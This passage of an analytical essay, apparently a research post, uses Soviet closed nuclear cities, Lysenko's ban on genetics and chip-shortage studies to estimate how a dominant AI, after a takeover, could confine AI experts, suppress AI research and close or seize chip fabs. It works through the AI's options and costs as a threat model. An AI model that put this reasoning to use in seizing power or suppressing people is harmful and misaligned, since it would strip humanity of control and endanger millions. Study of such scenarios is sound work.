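The prisoners ate and slept better than those in ordinary labour camps and did no hard physical work. They could also hope for release if they solved their assigned problem. Some continued similar work after their release. According to records at the Iofe Center, an engineer named Tsirulnikov worked in a prison bureau in Perm from 1941 to 1945, then became chief designer at a factory in the same city.

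The secret police also shot many other engineers in the late 1930s. The system cost more than Soviet leaders seem to have thought. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarises research by the historian Asif Siddiqi, who found that the illusion of free labour led the police to arrest people for their skills. They "recruited" geologists this way to work in mines. The government also lost the work these people would have done if they had been free. Tupolev designed a good bomber in captivity, but he might have designed it sooner if he had not spent a year in a cell.

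### Towns that were not on the map

The atomic bomb project needed far more people than a prison bureau could hold. From 1946 the government built ten closed nuclear cities, mostly in the Urals and western Siberia. Two designed weapons, five made plutonium or enriched uranium, and three assembled warheads. The government also closed towns for missile and other military work, and in 2001 Russia acknowledged 42 closed cities in total.

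Soviet physicists designed their first atomic and hydrogen bombs at Arzamas-16, about 400 kilometres from Moscow. It stood on the site of a monastery at Sarov, and officials removed the name Sarov from all maps in 1947. They first called the place Arzamas-60, then changed the number because it revealed the distance to the real city of Arzamas. They also left its residents out of the published census.

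The restricted area was a rough hexagon of 232 square kilometres, so the double fence around it must have been nearly 60 kilometres long. Laboratories and factories inside had their own fences and armed patrols. In 1947 the site had 1,400 guards, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*.

New residents signed an agreement not to reveal anything that might help someone find the city, including the names of nearby rivers and lakes. Residents could not make personal phone calls to the outside world, and censors read all their letters. At first they could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. A security officer had to approve each trip and checked how long it took. From about 1954 some workers could take holidays elsewhere, but those who spent them inside the fence got a bonus of half a month's pay. In 1957 every resident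 received a pass to leave for a day at a time.

Security inside the laboratories was just as strict. The authorities did not trust typists, so scientists had to write their reports by hand, using code words such as "zero points" for neutrons. Informers reported on the scientists, and the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, had bodyguards day and night.

In return, the residents lived well. The physicist Lev Altshuler recalled very high salaries and much better supplies of food and goods than elsewhere, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). Ozersk, which made plutonium, was grim until Stalin died in 1953. Later its residents had good flats, special holiday resorts and, at one point, two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen. When the government asked them in 1989 and 1999 whether to open the city, they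 voted to keep it closed.

People who had moved away could not vote, and by 1999 many residents saw the fence as protection from crime. Still, the votes suggest that people confined in comfort can come to support their confinement, and guarding them is much easier if most would rather stay.

### Who else was inside the fence?

To enclose the scientists, the Soviet Union also had to enclose their families and the teachers, doctors and shop workers who served them. The figures below are from around 2000, when the nuclear workforce had already shrunk. They count all employees of the nuclear plants and institutes, including technicians and support staff.

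| Place and source | Residents | Nuclear workers | Residents per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten cities, Bukharin and colleagues | 750,000 | 130,000 | 5.8 |
| All ten cities, GAO | 760,000 | 122,000 | 6.2 |
| Sarov, Bukharin and colleagues | 83,000 | 21,000 to 23,000 | About 4 |

The sources are *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) and *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Neither gives a separate count of scientists. If one worker in five was a scientist or senior engineer, which is only a guess, the cities enclosed about 30 people for every scientist or senior engineer.

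The controls also applied outside the fence. Residents of the surrounding zone needed permits, and visitors could not stay overnight or even pick mushrooms there. When families travelled, they had to keep their home town secret. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* quotes Nadezhda Kutepova, who visited her grandmother every summer as a child. Her parents told her never to say where she was from, and to walk away from anyone who kept asking.

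The builders fared much worse. At least 15 labour camps, which held about 100,000 prisoners, supplied workers for the nuclear sites. Most of these prisoners knew nothing about physics, but they could reveal where the cities were. The police therefore chose people with years left to serve, sent them to the remote Vorkuta camps when the work was done, and made them settle in the far north or Central Asia after their release. The first of them were allowed to return to central Russia in 1955.

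A dominant AI would not need all of this. The Soviet government hid its cities from foreign spies and bombers, but an AI that already held power everywhere would have no such enemies. It could also separate experts from their families or run the towns with robots. But if it wanted the experts to cooperate, keeping them with their families would probably help, and it would then control far more people than it had set out to watch.

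### What got out?

Fencing off the sites hid what people there knew much better than it hid the buildings. By 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet plant that made plutonium or enriched uranium, mostly from the air and from space. But it missed a major change, the move to centrifuges, which enriched uranium much more efficiently than the older method. A pilot centrifuge plant started work in 1957, and Soviet engineers completed a full industrial plant in 1964. That year, American intelligence still judged it unlikely that centrifuges were producing significant amounts of enriched uranium.

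Some of the worst leaks came from foreign scientists whom the government allowed to leave. German and Austrian scientists had helped the project after the war, and Soviet officials knew that most would eventually return home. The officials kept these scientists away from weapons design as far as possible and made them wait two years before leaving. Even so, Bukharin writes that they gave the West much of its early information about the project. One of them, Gernot Zippe, patented a centrifuge design in the West. Soviet officials did not challenge the patent, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using centrifuges.

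Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran a plutonium workshop at Ozersk, recalled that his staff packed plutonium into boxes without knowing how much each contained, and that the security rules often endangered them. They obeyed partly out of fear, but Bukharin thinks patriotism and a sense of purpose also mattered.

### Andrei Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked at Arzamas-16 for nearly 20 years. When Sakharov visited in 1949, the physicist Yakov Zeldovich warned him that it was better to know as little as possible about anything that did not concern him.

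Sakharov kept the weapons secrets but voiced his political opinions. In 1961 he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume nuclear tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other officials. In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. Readers passed copies around, and foreign newspapers printed it. The government then barred him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. From 1980 to 1986 the government confined him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

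Two decades of fences, informers and privileges did not stop Sakharov from thinking for himself. This might not worry a dominant AI, which would care much less about what experts believed than about what they could build. But Sakharov also got a long essay out of the country while the state was watching him closely. A description of a better learning algorithm could be much shorter, which might make it easier to smuggle out.

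### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the scientists lost the money that had kept them comfortable. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, according to the National Academies. Guards' wages fell too. Scientists could now leave the country, and foreign governments feared that some would sell their skills to states such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

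In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research, such as developing cancer drugs or making reactors safer. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reports that senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian earned about $4.

Pay of $21 a day is very little for an expert in nuclear or biological weapons. At that rate, a working year of 220 days would cost about $4,600 per scientist. Officials estimated that the former Soviet Union had 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, so paying all of them full time would have cost between $140 million and $350 million a year, before equipment and overheads. The Moscow centre received $283 million for projects over about seven years.

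The money paid for only part of the scientists' time. In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the Moscow centre and a similar one in Ukraine, three-quarters of them for four and a half months or less. Under the agreements, auditors could not check what the scientists did for the rest of the year. Four military institutes that had worked on biological weapons never applied for funding, so the programme could not reach their staff.

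Other American programmes had similar problems. One programme for the closed cities had spent $15.9 million by the end of 2000, 70% of it in the United States, and employed about 370 people. Most of the scientists it paid were still working on Russian weapons. According to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1999 audit found that some scientists in American programmes were also helping other countries' weapons programmes. In cases that auditors later examined, about 15% of the scientists were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008).

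The best evidence that the payments helped is a survey of more than 600 Russian scientists, published in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). About a fifth of them said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that the figure was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not.

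Grants may not explain all of the difference, because scientists who won them may also have had better prospects at home. The nuclear ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed the people who had designed the bombs. Considering a job in Iran is also very different from taking one. Still, the result suggests that modest pay can reduce the temptation to leave. But one in eight would be far too many for a dominant AI if a few experts could build a rival.

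### Working and stopping

The Soviet record suggests that confining a large number of experts would be fairly easy. If a dominant AI wanted to confine 100,000 AI and chip experts, around the middle of the wide range that present-day counts allow, its closed towns would hold 600,000 people at six residents per expert. That is fewer than the ten Soviet nuclear cities held, and the Soviet Union built those with prison labour and paper files while recovering from a devastating war. The AI's towns would also cost less to run, because experts forbidden to work would not need laboratories or reactors.

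The Soviet government only needed enough physicists to build its bombs, so if it overlooked a good one, it lost a useful employee. A dominant AI that overlooked a good AI researcher might face a rival AI which that person helped build. It would also have to stop other people from learning to build AI, whereas Soviet universities kept training new physicists.

It is also easier to check that people are working than that they have stopped. Beria could see whether his scientists had produced a bomb, but a guard can't see whether a mathematician is thinking about learning algorithms, so the AI would also have to control computers and conversations.

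Finally, the scientists at Arzamas-16 had interesting work, high status and a cause that many of them believed in. Experts whom an AI had ordered to give up their life's work would have less reason to cooperate, even if it fed them well. The Soviet campaign against genetics is a closer precedent, because the government wanted those scientists to stop their research.

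## How far did Soviet repression suppress genetics?

In August 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics. Officials dismissed biologists across the country, and students were taught that genes did not exist. Most genetics research stopped. But within ten years geneticists had a large new institute, and within twenty they could work openly again.

### What Lysenko claimed

By the 1930s geneticists had strong evidence that parents pass on traits through genes on chromosomes. Genes sometimes change at random, but not to suit the conditions a plant or animal has lived in. A plant breeder therefore has to cross many plants and select the best offspring, generation after generation.

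Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, denied that genes existed. He thought living things could inherit changes their parents had acquired, so farmers could "retrain" a crop by altering its surroundings. According to Parisi's *Genetics in the Soviet Union* (1966), Lysenko believed that grafting or unusual conditions would "shatter" a plant's heredity and let it absorb new traits. Under this doctrine, biologists were expected to confirm that rye could turn into wheat and fir into pine.

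Lysenko became famous for vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter wheat and sowing them in spring. Chilling speeds up a plant's development, but the next generation doesn't inherit the effect. By 1935 the technique had proved very laborious, and it was sometimes harmful because fewer of the chilled seeds sprouted.

In *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019), Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky attribute Lysenko's rise mainly to hunger and politics. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, and the government wanted quick results. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. When his methods failed, he blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

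### Vavilov's arrest and the 1948 session

Nikolai Vavilov, the best-known Soviet geneticist, collected seeds in about 50 countries. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that his organisation had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers in 1925. He also ran the national academy of agricultural sciences until 1935. The police shot his successor as head of the academy during Stalin's Great Purge, and Lysenko took over in 1938.

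The next year Lysenko and his chief ideologist complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940. A court sentenced him to death, then reduced the sentence to 20 years. He died of starvation in prison in January 1943.

Soviet schools and universities went on teaching genetics after these arrests, and biologists went on criticising Lysenko. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for official measures against them. Stalin agreed, and reviewed the speech Lysenko would give at a special session of the agricultural academy.

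About 700 people attended the session, which ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so anyone who disagreed with him was defying the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and four more did so later. The eighth, Iosif Rapoport, was expelled from the party and could not return to science for about ten years.

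On 23 August the minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. Moscow State University dismissed its entire departments of genetics and Darwinism. Officials withdrew textbooks and destroyed them, along with the mutant strains that geneticists had bred for experiments.

Rem Petrov, a medical student in Voronezh from 1948 to 1953, recalls in *The Man Who Dared* that his teachers said genes did not exist and that genetics was a tool of imperialism. Someone from the regional party committee monitored every biology lecture.

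### How many people did it take?

Nobody has a full count of the victims. The table gives the main partial figures, most of them from Borinskaya and colleagues.

| Group | Killed or died in prison | Imprisoned or exiled, then freed | Lost their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agricultural academy's 52 full members, 1936–38 | 12 | No figure | No figure |
| Vavilov's plant institute (incomplete list) | At least 10 | 12 | More than 26 |
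| University teachers, autumn 1948 | No figure | No figure | 127, including 66 professors |
| The whole country after the 1948 session | No figure | No figure | "Several thousands", including people who were only demoted |

Another common figure is that more than 3,000 biologists were dismissed or imprisoned over the whole campaign. The number in the last row of the table is similar, but it includes demotions, while this figure includes people imprisoned before 1948. The number of deaths is even less certain. Borinskaya and colleagues write that many geneticists and agronomists were shot in the Great Purge, but that exact numbers are unavailable. The Purge also killed people in every other profession, so some of these scientists might have died regardless of their views on heredity.

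If the total was about 3,000, the government stopped most genetics by punishing roughly one in 60,000 of its citizens. The suppression was targeted, but the police could concentrate on so few people partly because everyone else already feared them. Yuri Polyansky, a biologist who lost his post as head of Leningrad State University, recalled fearing that he would incriminate his friends under torture. The government also had censors, informers and party officials in lecture halls, so a system that watched nearly everybody helped it remove a small number of experts.

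### Farms, pianos and nuclear physics

Most of the geneticists who lost their jobs in 1948 were still alive ten years later. According to Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*, a history by someone who joined the Novosibirsk genetics institute in 1958, one managed a state farm and another played the piano for a living. Nikolai Dubinin, the informal leader of Soviet geneticists, worked at a forestry institute. Some plant breeders never stopped using genetics. Pavel Lukyanenko, for example, who had bred a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust disease, told the 1948 session that he had used Lysenko's approach.

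Nuclear physicists, who had a privileged position, gave geneticists their most important protection. Party officials had planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity too, but dropped it because they needed nuclear weapons. In 1955 about 300 scientists, including the bomb designers Khariton and Zeldovich, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, though he stayed on as an adviser to Khrushchev.

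The physicists also had a practical argument. Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests had made the effects of radiation on heredity an urgent subject, and nobody could study them without geneticists. Ichikawa's *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony* reports, from the Academy of Sciences archives, that five leading physicists tried to delay the election of the Academy's president in 1956, partly because Dubinin still had no institute. The next year one of them, Pyotr Kapitsa, told colleagues that biologists would decide a future war.

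Much of the new research went on under other names. Mokulsky, a physicist at the Institute of Molecular Genetics in Moscow, writes that the institute began in 1958 as the "Radiobiological Department" of the country's main atomic energy institute. Only one of its five laboratory heads was a radiobiologist. The department belonged to the secret ministry that ran the nuclear programme, which made it hard for Lysenko's supporters to interfere. The Academy of Sciences similarly called its molecular biology institute the Institute of Radiation and Physicochemical Biology.

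The Institute of Cytology and Genetics, founded in Novosibirsk in 1957, was less well disguised. Mikhail Lavrentyev, the mathematician in charge of the Academy's Siberian branch, put cytology (the study of cells) first in the name because few people knew the word. Lysenko's supporters weren't fooled and sent commissions to inspect the institute. According to Science First Hand, when one commission was pressing Lavrentyev to close it, a colleague phoned him from the next room, making it seem that the Central Committee was overruling the commission. Khrushchev had Dubinin removed as director in 1960, but by 1961 the institute had more than 280 employees.

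### Summer schools and foreign papers

Other geneticists taught unofficially. By the late 1950s Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who had spent years doing research in Germany, was running a summer school at a biological station in the Urals. Petrov, by then working on radiation and ashamed of how little genetics he knew, spent his annual leave there in 1959. He learned the basics using fruit flies and attended an outdoor conference that no official body had organised. Petrov later became vice-president of the Academy of Sciences.

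The students and teachers could also learn from countries that had not banned genetics. Researchers in Britain worked out the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, when Soviet genetics was at its lowest point. The physicist Igor Tamm ran a seminar at the atomic energy institute where biologists, some of them unemployed, explained such discoveries from foreign publications. This let Soviet scientists catch up on years of progress without repeating the work.

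Not all of the Soviet Union's allies copied the ban. East German biologists largely ignored Lysenko, and Hungarians were criticising him openly by 1953, but his doctrine lasted until the mid-1960s in Romania. China's government officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956 but soon began persecuting geneticists again, along with other scientists.

### Recovery after 1964

Lysenko lost his protector when the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In November the party newspaper, *Pravda*, published Dmitri Belyaev's plan for reviving genetics. Belyaev, Dubinin's successor in Novosibirsk, wanted new university courses, a society and journal for geneticists, and trained geneticists in every plant- and animal-breeding institute. The Academy opened a genetics institute in Moscow in 1966. In 1977 the Radiobiological Department left the nuclear ministry and became the Institute of Molecular Genetics.

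Teaching had begun to recover earlier in a few places. Leningrad State University offered lectures on genetics again in 1955, and one of its professors published a textbook in 1963, the first since the ban. Novosibirsk's new university brought in scientists from Moscow and Leningrad to lecture to its first biology students. But many of Lysenko's supporters kept their jobs and trained successors. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. *Lysenko unemployed* (Gordin, 2018) therefore rejects the usual story of a simple rise and fall, and stresses that a discredited theory's institutions also have to be dismantled.

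Historians have no agreed figure for how far the ban set Soviet genetics back, and the damage varied by subject. The CIA's *Soviet Research on Radiological Safety* judged Soviet work on radiation and heredity to be about level with American work. Physicists had sheltered this part of genetics the most. But in 1957 a leading Soviet biophysicist admitted that the country was far behind in studying the molecules of living tissue. Students had gone 15 years without a new genetics textbook, and according to some accounts, Soviet biology never fully recovered.

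Experienced researchers could restart quickly once they had somewhere to work, although replacing a generation of teachers took much longer. The Novosibirsk institute began breeding a new kind of sugar beet in 1958, and by 1961 it had a strain that yielded 15% more per hectare.

### Would a worldwide ban leave anyone to restart?

Discoveries made abroad and people whom the state had protected helped Soviet genetics recover. An AI that controlled the whole world could remove much of this help.

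Under a worldwide ban on AI research, no foreign country would continue the work. People might still have old papers, textbooks and downloaded models, which would be far harder to remove than the textbooks in Soviet libraries, but they would be starting from what was known at the time of the takeover. Soviet geneticists who came back in 1957 could read about the nine years of work they had missed, whereas after nine years of a worldwide ban there might be almost nothing new to read.

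Protected specialists are more likely to exist, at least at first. If the dominant AI needed people to run its data centres and fabs, it would have to leave some engineers with their skills and equipment, and they could secretly help others, as the physicists did. Once it had enough robots, it could do without them. It could still miss a statistician or neuroscientist who worked on learning algorithms under another name, as geneticists did when they called their work radiobiology, unless it watched or banned those subjects too. But it would be a much better inspector than Lysenko's commissions, since it could read and understand every paper.

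The Soviet ban also depended on particular rulers. Biologists gained some freedom after Stalin died and much more after Khrushchev fell, when most of those dismissed in 1948 were still young enough to work or teach. A dominant AI might never die or lose power. If it kept a ban in place for 50 years, nearly everyone who had trained a frontier model would be dead or very old, and their unwritten skills would be lost unless they had taught someone in secret.

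In some ways, though, AI research would be harder to suppress than genetics was. MIRI estimates that about ten million people have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI, so removing 3,000 would leave plenty who could learn the rest. The Soviet government also didn't need to stop every geneticist. It wanted obedience and someone to blame for bad harvests, and a few dozen people discussing genes in a forest did it no harm. A similar group discussing learning algorithms could seriously threaten a dominant AI if Byrnes is right that a rival could run on a few gaming graphics cards.

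If a rival needed thousands of accelerators, the AI could safely ignore most such groups. Geneticists could teach with fruit flies and a microscope, but people who had lost their chips could discuss AI for years and still be unable to train a powerful model.

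## Who would be harmed if chip production stopped?

An AI that closed chip factories to stop people from building a rival would also cut off chips for cars, hospitals and power stations. The harm would depend mainly on which factories it closed, because most of the equipment that keeps people alive runs on older and cheaper chips than the ones used to train AI.

### Which products need which chips?

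Accelerators, servers and new phones need processors made with the newest or nearly the newest manufacturing processes. Most other electronic products use chips made with older processes, which the industry calls "mature nodes". These chips do jobs that don't need tiny transistors, such as switching currents, reading sensors and controlling motors.

Products with leading-edge chips also need older ones. LaPedus notes in *TSMC, China Foundries Ramp Up New Fabs For Mature Nodes* that phones and computers still contain older chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* lists AI server power supplies among their uses. Stopping production of older chips would therefore also stop production of new phones and AI servers. Carmakers would still have most of the chips they need if only leading-edge production stopped.

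| Product | Main chips | What makers could do without leading-edge chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | Leading-edge accelerators, older chips for power | Build much slower ones |
| Phones and laptops | Leading-edge processors, older chips for power and radio | Build slower ones |
| Cars | Mostly older chips, with newer ones for self-driving | Carry on with fewer features |
| Power grids, water plants and factories | Mostly older chips, in controllers, sensors and motor drives | Carry on |
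| Medical devices | Mostly older chips, with newer processors in some scanners | Mostly carry on |
| Weapons | Mostly older chips | Mostly carry on |

The average car contains more than 1,700 chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, a US government survey of 97 companies. Of these companies, 44% couldn't tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, so they would struggle to predict which products a halt would affect.

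### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

During the pandemic, carmakers could not get enough older types of chips, even though the fabs were still running. S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million cars and other light vehicles in 2021, about a tenth of what the industry had made in 2018, and by another 3 million in 2022. The estimate compares the cuts that carmakers announced with what they had probably planned to build. Autocar's *Vehicle production unlikely to rebound in 2023* gives slightly higher figures of over 10 million and about 3.5 million.

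Before the pandemic, carmakers' suppliers waited three or four months for the chips they ordered. In 2021 and 2022 the wait grew to a year or more. Chipmakers had little spare capacity for older processes because they had invested mostly in newer ones. By the first half of 2023, lost vehicle production had fallen to about 524,000 vehicles, partly because carmakers had learned to plan around a limited supply.

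Carmakers used the chips they had in their most profitable models, and some made more money than before. Prices also rose for household appliances and medical devices, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. If no one intervened in a longer shortage, companies might again send chips to whoever paid most, and hospitals would sometimes be outbid.

### How cheap chips stopped car factories

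In late 2025, a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia halted car production on two continents. Nexperia is a Dutch firm with a Chinese owner, and it makes very simple chips, such as diodes and single transistors. The Dutch government took control of the company that autumn because it feared losing important technology. Just Auto reports that on 4 October China restricted exports of the chips Nexperia makes there.

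About 80% of Nexperia's production capacity was in China, according to S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* The analysts looked at parts lists for around 100 recent vehicles and found dozens to hundreds of Nexperia chips in every vehicle. A car built in Europe could have as many as 600.

Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025) reports that Nexperia then stopped sending wafers to its own Chinese assembly plant, which had handled about half the company's volume, because the local managers refused to pay for them.

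Honda stopped production in Mexico, and its finance chief told investors that the company would ship 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America, WardsAuto reports. Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) puts the cost at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. If all of that cost came from the North American vehicles, Honda lost around $9,000 for each one it didn't ship. Even 600 Nexperia parts per vehicle, at a guessed five cents each, would have cost $30. Honda also planned short stoppages in China and Japan around the new year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan*.

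Buyers had to find a different source for each kind of part, because Nexperia sells so many kinds that no single competitor could supply them all. Yet these parts should have been among the easiest to replace, since several companies make equivalents. Nexperia's Chinese business took 330 days to set up a new supply of wafers inside China, even with the country full of working fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the Dutch company booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of its Chinese units.

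Carmakers were short of chips again in November 2026, this time because of AI. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia's interim chief executive said the company was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity to parts for data centres. The head of STMicroelectronics, a large European chipmaker, said foundries and packaging firms were doing the same. If only AI chip production stopped, some of that capacity might return to making chips for cars and industrial equipment.

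### What would a war over Taiwan cost?

Studies of a war over Taiwan come closest to estimating the harm from a sudden halt in chip production. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output.

In this model, the war lasts a year and nobody uses nuclear weapons. Losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge processors and 31% of less advanced ones. China stops exporting its older chips, and shortages of materials reduce production elsewhere. Outside China, output falls by 75% for advanced electronics and by 65% for cars, machinery and other products that use older chips.

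However, part of the $10.6 trillion has little to do with chips. It comes from an assumed halt in trade between the United States and China, fighting that disrupts ports across East Asia, and panic in financial markets. The same study's blockade scenario is a better guide to the loss of chips alone. In that scenario, output falls by 60% for advanced electronics and 30% for products with older chips, and the world economy shrinks by 5.3%, or almost $6 trillion.

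Both scenarios assume that a factory's output falls by the same percentage as its supply of chips, since a car missing one chip is still unfinished. The Nexperia dispute supports this assumption, at least for the first few months. Bloomberg Economics thinks that if every factory that uses chips stopped during a war, world output would fall by more than 15%.

Other estimates differ widely. Vision of Humanity cites a figure of $2.7 trillion for a blockade, less than half of Bloomberg's. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* estimates that well over $2 trillion of activity would be at risk, but this is a minimum and counts sales and trade rather than lost output. According to Tripp Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a confidential industry report from 2022 found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output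 by 11% and China's by 16%. Bloomberg's figures are lower, at 6.6% and 11%, even though they assume a war.

Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, while the report that Mickle saw estimated that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips for several months.

None of these studies estimates deaths. They also barely cover what happens after the first year, when the equipment people already own would start to matter more than the products they could no longer buy.

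### Stopping some chips or all of them

Suppose the dominant AI permanently stops production of leading-edge chips only. Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of world output, according to Bloomberg Economics. If a third of that output depends on leading-edge chips, which is a guess, the direct loss would be a little under 2% of world output. Knock-on effects might double that loss.

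The loss would then shrink as companies redesigned their products to use less advanced chips. Huawei already sells phones with 7-nanometre-class processors, though a new design takes a year or more. At first, phone and computer makers would compete with carmakers for capacity in older fabs, which could cause another chip shortage like the one in 2021.

If all chip production stopped, the world would probably lose between 5% and 15% of its output in the first year. The lower figure leaves out knock-on effects, and the higher one includes damage from a war. The loss would grow each year that production stayed stopped.

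| Time since the halt | Only leading-edge production stops | All production stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | New phones, laptops and AI servers are scarce. World output is perhaps 2% to 4% lower. | Factories that make cars, machinery and electronics have mostly closed. World output is perhaps 5% to 15% lower, but most existing equipment works. |
| 3 years | Companies sell slower phones and computers. Much of the loss is over. | Spare parts are running out, and repairers take chips from broken or less important machines. |
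| 10 years | Electronics are well behind where they would have been, with little direct danger to life. | Between a third and more than half of today's equipment has failed. Power, water and health care are unreliable wherever people have not returned to simpler machines. |

The ten-year figures for a total halt assume that 8% of working machines break each year. If nobody could repair them, 78% would still work after three years and 43% after ten. If people could repair half of the broken ones, 66% would still work after ten years. The 8% is a guess, and the true rate must vary a lot between a laptop and a power station.

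Chips seldom wear out. More often a fan, battery or capacitor fails, and a technician could replace that part without a new chip. But technicians today usually replace the whole circuit board, so they would have to relearn how to repair boards.

A system that depends on many parts fails more often than any one of them. Suppose a pumping station needs all ten of its electronic units to run. If each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Today the operator fits a spare and the pumps are soon running again. Without spares, the operator has to bypass the unit, take one from another station or run the pumps by hand.

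### Which failures could kill people?

Power cuts would probably be the most dangerous result, because water, food and health care all need electricity. Modern grids use electronic relays to disconnect a damaged line before the fault spreads. If a relay fails and nobody can replace it, operators must either shut down the line or risk destroying a transformer, which is much harder to replace. Solar and wind farms also need electronics to feed power into the grid.

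Water plants use electronic controllers for their pumps and for adding chlorine. Staff at a small plant could do much of this work by hand, but a large city would need many more trained workers. If workers made mistakes or the pumps stopped, people would drink dirty water, and diseases such as cholera and typhoid could spread.

Food would become scarcer more gradually. Farmers would lose tractors and harvesters, and less food would reach the cities as fertiliser plants, cold stores, lorries and ships failed. Rhodium Group expects that even a blockade of Taiwan could cause shortages of harvesting equipment and of spare parts for medical devices and telephone networks. Countries that import most of their food would be in the greatest danger, including some where farmers use few machines.

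In hospitals, the first to die would probably be people who depend on a particular machine. Most people with kidney failure die within weeks without dialysis. A pacemaker's battery lasts roughly ten years, and surgeons then replace the whole device, so nearly everyone who has one today would need another within the period covered by the table. Later, breakdowns in drug factories and laboratories could affect far more patients.

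There is a good argument that a total halt in chip production need not kill many people. In 1960 the world had about three billion people and almost no chips, yet it had power grids, water treatment and hospitals. Engineers could go back to mechanical switches and relays. Hospitals and utilities use far fewer chips than phones and cars do, so people could keep essential equipment going for years with parts from other devices. High prices alone would not prevent these repairs. ITIF (2025) cites a US government working paper which found that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%, and a hospital could afford that increase for the few chips it needs.

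But there are now more than eight billion people, and the factories that would make the old-fashioned switches have digital controls themselves. Nobody knows whether people could convert their equipment faster than it failed. They would have a much better chance if governments could decide who got the remaining chips, but a dominant AI might not allow that.

Any estimate of the death toll, from thousands to hundreds of millions, would be a guess. Still, about eight in every 1,000 people die each year, and if failing services raised that to just nine, more than eight million extra people would die annually. This assumes that the AI leaves working chips alone. If it disabled the computers already in power stations and hospitals, services would begin to fail at once, before anyone had time to adapt.

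### What would sparing the older fabs risk?

Leaving the older fabs open would prevent most of this harm. The dominant AI would also have to control only the few dozen advanced plants instead of more than 1,300 fabs. But people could use the open fabs to rebuild AI hardware. Fabs with good DUV machines might be making useful accelerators within three to five years, and others could supply chips for missiles.

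The AI could reduce the risk by removing only the immersion DUV machines, which print the finest patterns possible without EUV. The remaining fabs could still make diodes, power chips and simple controllers at about 65 nanometres and above. Carmakers would have to redesign some newer parts, but grids, water plants and hospitals could still get the supplies they need most.

Accelerators from these older fabs would be very poor. Nvidia's largest 65-nanometre graphics chip, from 2008, had 1.4 billion transistors, while the A100 has 54 billion. People would need dozens of the older chips to match one A100, and far more electricity. This would probably be enough to protect the AI unless someone could build a rival AI with a few gaming cards. In that case, the AI would have to worry about the cards people already had, whether or not the older fabs stayed open.

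## Would a dominant AI destroy the chip industry or take it over?

A dominant AI would run on the same kinds of chips that people could use to build a rival. Destroying the fabs would cut off its own supply, but keeping them running would require keeping alive thousands of engineers who could also make chips for someone else.

Even a small leak of chips from the seized plants could be dangerous. The world's AI computing capacity grew by about 24 million H100-equivalents in the year to September 2026. If workers diverted one chip in a thousand, people would gain 24,000 H100-equivalents a year. Running for a year, those chips could do about 60% of the computing that went into Grok 4.

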